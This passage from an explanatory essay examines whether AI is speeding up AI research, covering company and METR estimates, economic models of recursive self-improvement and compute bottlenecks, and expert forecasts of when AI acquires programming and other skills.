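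Further acceleration depends on whether these constraints tighten. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and says compute may become a more important limit as others disappear. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, which would help most in judging who is right.

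### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell coding agents, so their accounts of how much their own engineers achieve with them are also advertisements. Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors, because when METR's assessment came out it was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though Anthropic invited it to do the assessment and gave it free use of its models.

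But a company may also want its figures to look small. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version.

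METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks the company had already met it.

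Google DeepMind's finding of no acceleration appeared in a safety report, where it is reassuring, and Kavukcuoglu's more enthusiastic account appeared in an interview about how quickly the company was releasing models. These settings don't make either statement false. The most useful figures are those that go against their publisher's interests, such as Anthropic's 20% on the strong research decisions and OpenAI's count of tasks that needed human intervention.

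## Economic models of AI that improves AI software

METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before doesn't show whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Anthropic was also adding staff and chips, and it can't do that at the same rate forever. Economists therefore ask whether software would improve faster and faster, or progress would fade, if AI systems did all the research and the number of chips stayed the same. Most answers start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts that model to AI.

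### The growth model

Let S be the level of software, measured by its efficiency, so that when S doubles the same job takes half the compute. Let R be research effort. The growth rate of S is then

growth rate = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would double the pace, but it is usually lower because people duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or 1.52. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.4, the same researchers make progress 24% more slowly once software has doubled.

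The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If effort grows steadily, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. While people do the research, software can keep growing steadily at any positive r, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

Full automation changes this, because R then rises with S. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the extra researchers raise the pace of progress by 52%, while harder ideas lower it by 24%. The pace rises 15% overall, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the last. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the extra researchers raise the pace by 32%, harder ideas lower it by 29%, and the next doubling takes 1.07 times as long.

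In general, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes eight months, the two cases soon diverge:

| Doubling | Its length, r = 1.5 | Time since the start | Its length, r = 0.8 | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 5th | 4.6 months | 2.6 years | 10.6 months | 3.9 years |
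| 10th | 2.3 months | 3.9 years | 15 months | 9.3 years |
| 20th | 17 days | 4.8 years | 30 months | 28 years |

Twenty doublings make software about a million times as efficient. With r = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 62 months, so it must stop being accurate before then.

Automation can still speed up progress dramatically when r is below 1. If it suddenly multiplied research effort by 100, progress would become 6.3 times as fast even with λ = 0.4, and would then slow down only gradually. But an r below 1 does rule out the intelligence explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not happen if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.

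### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with that of software efficiency. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide. One runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

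Chan and colleagues then calculated how fast the loop would run. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio is still about right, since the data are not enough to estimate the two exponents separately. However, the speed of the loop depends on the difference between the exponents, not their ratio. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold rise would take 32 months instead of 17.

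The count of papers is also a weak measure. A count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work that largely produced residual connections, which transformers use to let information skip layers of the network. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software improved at the same rate every year.

They also tried measuring research effort at OpenAI directly. Since late 2022, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r just below 1. This method leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders. Academic research probably grew more slowly, so including it would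 raise r.

Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Because some software improvements help only in large training runs, past estimates may overstate r on fixed hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept making runs larger, and that with a fixed stock of chips, researchers would look for methods that suit small ones. Most estimates also leave out post-training, and including it would raise r.

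A more basic difficulty is what S measures. Researchers have mostly estimated r from training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Applying the estimates requires assuming that a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth twice as many researchers, and nobody knows whether it is. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world, whereas one exceptional researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

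### When experiments need compute

The simple model also lets AI researchers make progress without any extra chips for experiments. A common correction treats research effort as a product of labour and compute, each raised to a power. On Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, it would be

research effort = labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)

With compute fixed, eight times as much labour then only doubles research effort. This divides every estimate of r by three, so the range falls from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the loop fades. The formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic raises labour to the power of 0.55, which gives a range of 0.7–1.05, and the highest estimate just passes the threshold.

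This formula still assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute to some extent. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages at a café double while the price of dishwashing machines stays the same. If the café ends up with twice as many machines per worker, the elasticity is 1. If it ends up with four times as many, the elasticity is 2, and machines replace workers easily. If the ratio stays the same, the elasticity is 0, as with lorries that each need a driver.

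If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to what one input can achieve alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, calculates this limit for AI research. The calculation assumes that labour and compute start out equally important, and that compute stays fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
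|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | 266 times | no limit |

One well-known estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, AI researchers could make software progress at most about six times as fast as today on existing chips, however many there were and however capable. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

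### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so they could check how much more compute the companies used per employee.

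The baseline calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose about sixfold each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute. This suggests that AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

Their other calculation counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, instead of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest run uses 100 times as much of it, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet the companies didn't replace experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion on fixed chips would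 then require a negative β, with each discovery making the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to produce an explosion.

The data can't show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, so the calculation can hardly show companies changing it. It also differs greatly from an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which attributes about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

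The baseline result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. The limit at that value would still be several hundred times today's pace.

### Whether compute has to stop the loop

Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of compute would hardly matter early in an explosion but might end it later. He gives several reasons for not relying on estimates from the rest of the economy. Those estimates come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, but an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Finally, elasticities are usually higher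 over longer periods, because companies reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, and AI researchers who think fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Davidson also finds the limits in the table implausibly low. With unlimited brilliant labour, a company could design every experiment better, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and optimise all of its code. He thinks these changes together would probably give at least a tenfold speed-up. Nobody has tried this, so a sceptic can disagree, and Davidson concedes that the sceptic's position is a reasonable one to explore.

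His best argument is that compute matters to research only because experiments use it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling software efficiency therefore doubles both labour and experiments. The elasticity then no longer matters, and the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the simple model.

This fails if useful experiments have to be almost as large as the largest training runs. A company with better algorithms will normally use them to train a more capable model with the same chips, rather than the same model with fewer, so an experiment on that scale still takes up as large a share of its chips as before. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen,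 yet algorithms have kept improving.

The reply is a strong argument against the claim that researchers always need such experiments. It is a weaker guide to what would happen if the supply of chips were fixed, because total compute and the number of researchers grew enormously in the same ten years. Small experiments have produced some methods that work at full scale, such as the Muon optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, but nobody knows what share of future improvements they could produce.

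In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite limited compute. He defined this as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware.

### Adding hardware and revenue

AI can also help design chips and earn the money to buy them. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, July 2026) considers what might happen if AI boosted technology and production throughout the economy as well as its own development. It models research as a network in which progress in one field supplies inputs to others.

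In a simplified example, research effort depends on software efficiency multiplied by the quantity of hardware, and r is 0.6 for both software and hardware. Either loop would fade on its own. With both running, one doubling of research effort leads to 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 of hardware, which together raise research effort by 1.2 doublings, so growth accelerates.

With more fields, one can put the responses into a matrix whose entries show how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which the whole network amplifies a small improvement, is above 1. Chan and colleagues also report the paper's finding that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. There are no data on which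 tasks those would be or how much they would hold research back.

The hardware loop is also slow, so nearly all the progress in the first months of an explosion would have to come from software. Individual companies already have a revenue loop, in which better models bring in money for more chips. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still pay for most of their spending.

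### How close current systems are to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI has already started what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone speeds up progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. Their condition for it multiplies three numbers:

1. The return to research, which is r in the notation above. They set it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
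2. The increase in research effort from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Nobody has measured this directly.
3. The increase in the index from better software, which they put at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 4.5 points for each doubling.

The product has to exceed 1, so each point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points, and 4.5 increases of about 15% roughly double research effort, which is just enough to keep the pace of progress constant when r is 1.

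Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. If Claude made no difference to researchers' output in early 2025 and multiplied it by 4 in 2026, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised output by about 9%. A doubling of software would then raise research effort by 48%, well short of the required 100%. Cunningham and colleagues think 4 is very likely an overestimate, so the true increase is probably below 48%.

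But this is an average over more than a year, and most of the benefit probably came late. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. If Anthropic's staff overestimated as much as the developers in METR's trial did, the true gain was 2.7-fold, and each of the last 8 points was worth 13%. The staff were also judging Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the gain doesn't correspond exactly to the 16 points.

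The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues used the older estimate that software efficiency triples every year. Epoch AI's later best guess is tenfold a year. If research effort is unchanged, the same formula then puts the threshold at about 7%, so 9% is enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

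The finding that AI is still below the threshold is therefore weak. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both contributed to the paper, wrote in a 2026 note for METR that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Any acceleration might also be narrow or brief. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that the economy needs, and the loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training that are easy to test until the other parts limit progress. For example, the chip limits how fast a kernel can run.

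### Limits on how fast research can go

Some research steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and experiments take time to run. The standard model leaves out these limits, so in it a company with enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In July 2026, Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, proposed a model that includes them. In his model, the current level of software determines how much research effort is useful at any moment, and effort beyond that amount adds almost nothing.

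Suppose existing software suggests 100 ideas that researchers can test separately. A thousand researchers can then work much faster than ten, but a million can work hardly any faster than a thousand. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends partly on whether better software gives researchers more ideas to test at once. If the fastest possible pace were one doubling a month, however good the software became, growth could reach 4,096-fold a year but never exceed that.

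According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the conventional model lets one infer from past growth rates whether the loop will explode, but in Trammell's model the outcome also depends on another parameter. This makes estimates of r less useful for predicting an explosion. Human research teams may never have been large enough to reach the limit on parallelization, in which case there is little historical evidence of where it is.

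In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of AI improvement takes. An AI system has to design its successor, and someone has to train and deploy that successor before it can start designing the next. The standard model instead treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain fed back instantly.

Ord proves that progress in steps can reach infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, however large the improvement per generation. He takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than three months, generation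 times stop shrinking there, and computers then become 16 times faster each year.

Large training runs alone take months, so a minimum of this kind is plausible. Companies can shorten the loop by improving an existing model with more post-training, or by improving the software around it, but Ord expects the gains from any one short loop to run out if the rest of the system stays the same. He considers it quite plausible that progress is exponential at human speed, then speeds up as AI takes over the research, then settles into a much faster exponential when generation times can't fall further, and finally levels off near some upper limit.

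Despite all this, an explosion could still be fast and dangerous. If each generation took three months and made software four times as efficient, software would become 256 times as efficient in a year. Growth can also keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity if each generation improves by more than the last. Trammell and Ord mainly show that the most extreme predictions of the standard model depend on assumptions that real research can't meet.

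### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam has long argued that intelligence gets harder to create as it increases. A mind twice as capable may be more than twice as hard to design, so a machine that doubled its intelligence would take longer to double it again.

In the growth model, this is the claim that r is below 1. Suppose that λ is 1 and that research effort doubles along with software. The next doubling then arrives sooner than the last if it takes 1.5 times as much work, and later if it takes 3 times as much. So "more than twice as hard" is the right threshold, at least in this simple case. Whether AI research exceeds it is an empirical question, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall on both sides. Naam's argument is better as an objection to Good's certainty than as evidence that progress will fade.

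The AI researcher Nathan Lambert bases his doubts on how models improve. His Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress* describes AI as improving at many tasks at once rather than becoming superhuman at a few. He expects models to reach 95% reliability on tasks they once managed 1% to 5% of the time. AI would write code and find bugs far better than people, but the systems people build with it would still face largely the same constraints.

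Lambert's view that AI improves evenly has held up poorly, since models have advanced fastest where a computer can check the answers. Besides, an explosion requires only that AI be good at AI research. His point about constraints holds up better, as Google DeepMind's report of no significant acceleration suggests. But his argument is compatible with r above 1 if constraints such as scarce chips and human review loosen as AI takes over more of the work.

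### Observations that would separate the models

Faster progress alone would not show that the feedback loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research, using a reproduction number like that of an epidemic. The effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and better tools or more staff can speed up progress while the number stays below 1.

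More specific measurements would do better:

| Measurement | Result that favours an explosion | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of research with more AI labour and the same chips | Keeps rising | Soon levels off, as with a low elasticity or Trammell's limit |
| Methods found in experiments a thousandth the size of a full training run | Work equally well at full size | Often fail at full size |
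| Gain in research effort per ECI point, for each new model | Above the threshold and rising | Stays below the threshold |
| Time from one model generation to the next | Keeps shrinking | Stops at a few months |
| Software progress while training compute stays the same | Continues at the old rate or faster | Slows sharply |

Levelling off in the first row could be caused by a shortage of chips or by each experiment having to wait for the results of the one before. To find out which, a company could add chips and run more experiments at once. That should help much more if chips were scarce.

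Most of this evidence can come only from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish the training compute of their recent models and their spending on staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. The best way to test substitution between labour and compute would be for a company to give its research teams random amounts of each, but this is expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

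## Where programming falls in the order of skills AI acquires

The growth models start from AI that can already do research. Programming is a route to such AI only if machines learn it fairly early, before most of the other skills research needs. People use at least three rankings of skills and often confuse them, which makes it hard to discuss clearly whether machines did learn programming early.

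### Date, difficulty and usefulness

One can rank skills by when machines acquired them, by how hard they are, or by how much they help with acquiring others. Chess and reading show how these rankings can differ. Most people find chess hard to play well, yet machines beat the best players as early as 1997, and Deep Blue's skill at chess helped it with nothing else. Machines learned to read later, although reading is easy for most adults and helps with almost everything.

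Difficulty can also be measured in more than one way. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says the standard way to show progress is to give models questions that fewer and fewer people can answer. By that measure, models that could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems were geniuses, yet they often failed at chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR therefore ranks tasks by how long they take people with the relevant expertise. Interviewer Daniel Filan objected that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation take about the same time for people who can do them, though far fewer people can do the second. Two reasonable measures of difficulty for people can therefore disagree, and neither has to match what is difficult for a machine.

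For the route to capable AI, the date and the usefulness of programming matter directly. Its difficulty matters only if it predicts the date.

### Why people expected programming to come late

People call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require solving all of AI. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", which describes problems so general that a fast method for one would give a fast method for thousands of others. Programming seemed to qualify because a program can be about anything. Writing payroll software requires knowing tax law, and writing Barstow's borehole programs required knowing geology, so a machine that could write any program people asked for would have to know everything people know.

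A shorter argument leads to the same conclusion, but it applies only to a machine that can write every possible program. Such a machine could write a program for any intellectual task, so it would have solved AI. No human programmer can write every possible program, so a machine could match the best human programmers and still fail to write a general AI. For a machine at the human level, only the argument from knowledge applies.

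In 1998, Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape being slowly flooded by computing power. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were lowlands, flooded half a century earlier, and the water had now reached the foothills, where he put chess and theorem proving. Programming wasn't on his map. When the physicist Max Tegmark redrew it for his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, he put programming and AI design on high ground, near science and art.

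Moravec's own peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which almost everyone can do. He had explained why in 1988, in an argument now called Moravec's paradox. Machines find it fairly easy to match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Perception and movement feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people aren't very good at it. People have been programming computers for only about 80 years, so on Moravec's reasoning programming should be among the easier skills for a machine, however hard it feels to people. The paradox doesn't rank programming against other recent skills, such as proving theorems or drafting contracts. It also fits language poorly, since speech is far older than programming but machines became fluent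 in both at about the same time.

Early studies of job automation drew on both ideas. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked which of 702 American occupations computers could take over, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand, then trained a program to extend the labels to the rest, using how much each job required dexterity, creativity and social skill. The program put the probability of automation at 92% for retail salespeople, 79% for truck drivers, 48% for computer programmers, 15% for electricians and only 4% for developers of application software. American job statistics define a programmer as someone who turns a developer's specification into code, so the study predicted that machines would take over coding long before design.

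Ten years later, in *GPTs are GPTs*, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues studied which jobs language models could speed up. Jobs that depended on programming and writing were more exposed than those that depended on science and critical thinking. The researchers measured time saved on tasks, not whole jobs replaced, but the change in programming's position is still striking.

### What AI researchers forecast

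*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from six venues, 15% of those who could be reached. In both surveys, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to. Each person was asked about only a few tasks, so a forecast could rest on as few as 24 answers in the first survey, compared with about 250 in the second.

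The smallest programming task was to write concise, readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. The larger ones included building a website that takes payments and carrying out a machine-learning study. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%:

| Task | Survey | Forecast | What happened |
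|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not by early 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 to 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Build a payment website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 | By 2026 |
| Download and fine-tune a language model | 2023 | 2028 | By early 2026 |
| Replicate a machine-learning study | 2023 | 2035 | Partly, by 2026 |
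| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet |
| Do a machine-learning study and write the paper | 2023 | 2042 | Partly |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |

Some of these outcomes are matters of judgment. Codex could write quicksort in 2021, but it had seen many versions of quicksort in training, and the survey seems to describe a system that works out the algorithm from examples. The agents in PostTrainBench fine-tuned language models with little help, which is close to the survey's task. CORE-Bench supplies the original code, so near-perfect scores on it don't show that a system can replicate a study from the paper alone. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system whose paper passed peer review, but at a workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference.

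Even with these allowances, the errors follow a pattern. The tasks that came early were in programming and mathematics, and the famous open problem came about 24 years early. The physical tasks in the table came late or haven't come at all.

Levermore (2023) noticed the same pattern when he scored the 2016 forecasts. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved by February 2023, and the experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), was 0.21. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts did know something about the order. But coding and text generation had progressed faster than they expected, and robotics and game playing slower. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* likewise counts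 six milestones that the experts predicted too early and six that they predicted too late. A forecaster can therefore be right about the average pace of AI but wrong about which skills come first, and for automatic programming the order matters more.

The forecasts for AI research were much later. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Europe expected it to take 80 years to automate the job of AI researcher, and those who had studied in North America expected it to take 124. Both groups expected the job of surgeon to be automated within 50 years. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, reports that the date for AI researchers moved about 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the 2025 journal version, adds that the other three jobs in the survey, truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson, all had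 later dates in 2023 than in 2016. Writing simple Python code was now first in the forecast order, and AI researcher was still last among the individual tasks and jobs.

Asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named one in the category "Computer and Mathematical", which is their own. This may be because they know the hard parts of their own work better than the hard parts of a surgeon's. Their answers were also inconsistent. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, which would include the tasks of AI research, but put the automation of AI researchers later. Grace and colleagues don't know why answers about tasks and occupations differ so much. In general, the wording of a question matters a great deal. People asked to name the year by which there was a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task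 put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a survey from late 2019, which fits between these two. Researchers then expected several near-term milestones sooner than they had in 2016, but still saw only a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060.

### A newer panel

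The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In November and December 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The score is rough because, as a reader pointed out, it represents only five problems out of 15.

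Not everyone underestimated progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey forecasting 2025 were about right on benchmarks overall. But forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting five, and people who volunteer for such a survey probably follow AI closely.

The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 put programming well ahead of other office work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

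| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take people eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050 | 2047 |

The forecasts in the second row assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Strictly, they are forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that it has happened. The experts expected about 20 years between AI managing a good day's programming and AI managing the rest of desk work.

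The first date already looks too late. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16, a ratio of at least five. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, whose 50% horizon is about a working week, its 80% horizon is about eight hours, which would be roughly four years ahead of the experts' median. The second date isn't necessarily as wrong, because the panel could be too pessimistic about programming but roughly right about everything else.

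### Programming beside other work in 2026

Mathematics is the closest comparison. In 2024, models were much better at routine programming than at research mathematics. By late 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on a Putnam paper, and a year later AI had helped settle problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. Nothing in programming has been as dramatic, though it is hard to say what would count, since programming has few famous unsolved problems.

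AI was further behind on freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, using projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, animations, product designs and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

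The median project in the index took the freelancer about 11.5 hours. Astra should complete about 75% of software tasks that long if its success falls with task length as steeply as in the worked example of METR's curve, with 80% success at a fifth of the 50% horizon. It completed about 21% of the freelance projects. Part of the gap comes from the marking, since maintainers in METR's study would have merged only about half of the patches that passed their tests, and a similar reduction would bring 75% below 40%. The rest presumably reflects the work itself, much of which involves images, sound or specialised design software. The calculation is crude because project lengths vary enormously, but it suggests that Astra is considerably better at programming than at design.

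However, the gap is closing quickly. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is hard to reconcile with a wait of more than 20 years for other desk work, unless the remaining projects are far harder than those that agents can already do.

Physical work comes last in almost any ranking of the skills AI will acquire. An electrician works in a different building every time, can start a fire by making a mistake, and can't undo a hole in the wall. Frey and Osborne were roughly right about electricians, but they wrongly put software developers even further from automation.

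### Why coding came early

Writers on the subject usually give some mix of four causes: computers can check code automatically, there is a great deal of it to learn from, companies will pay for it, and the people who build AI are programmers themselves. If a cause is enough by itself, other skills that share it should have come early too. The entries here are rough judgments:

| Skill | Automatic checking | Plentiful data | Commercial demand | Developers' own expertise | Progress by late 2026 |
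|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | Yes | High | Yes | Very strong |
| Mathematics | Yes | Some | Low | Some | Very strong |
| Essays and letters | No | Yes | High | Little | Strong |
| Driving | Partly | Yes | High | Little | In some cities |
| Chip design | Mostly | Little | High | Some | Weak without engineers |
| House wiring | No | Little | High | None | Very weak |

Commercial demand is a poor explanation for this order, since almost nobody pays for proofs about prime numbers, while an enormous number of companies would pay for driverless lorries. Demand probably explains why companies put so much effort into AI coding once it worked, but not why it worked.

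The supply of training data explains the order better than whether results can be checked automatically. OpenAI trained the first version of Codex only to predict text, with no reward for passing tests, so plentiful code was enough for AI to start programming. AI learned to write essays the same way, though nobody can write a program that reliably tells good essays from bad ones. Rein makes this point about fiction, and gives it as a reason why METR tests software. Driving doesn't fit this explanation well, because car companies have vast amounts of video and still needed many years. A driving system has to be right almost every time, while a programmer can discard bad attempts and keep one that works.

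Automatic checking explains what happened after 2024 better than it explains the start. Epoch AI points out that companies had also deliberately targeted the areas where progress sped up. They chose those areas partly because they were easy to check, so the effect of checking is hard to separate from the effect of effort. Mathematics is the best evidence that checking itself speeds up progress, because it had much less data and far less demand than programming. But checking isn't enough. The best evidence of this is chip design, where software can test a layout against hundreds of rules, but the tests are slow and companies keep their best designs secret.

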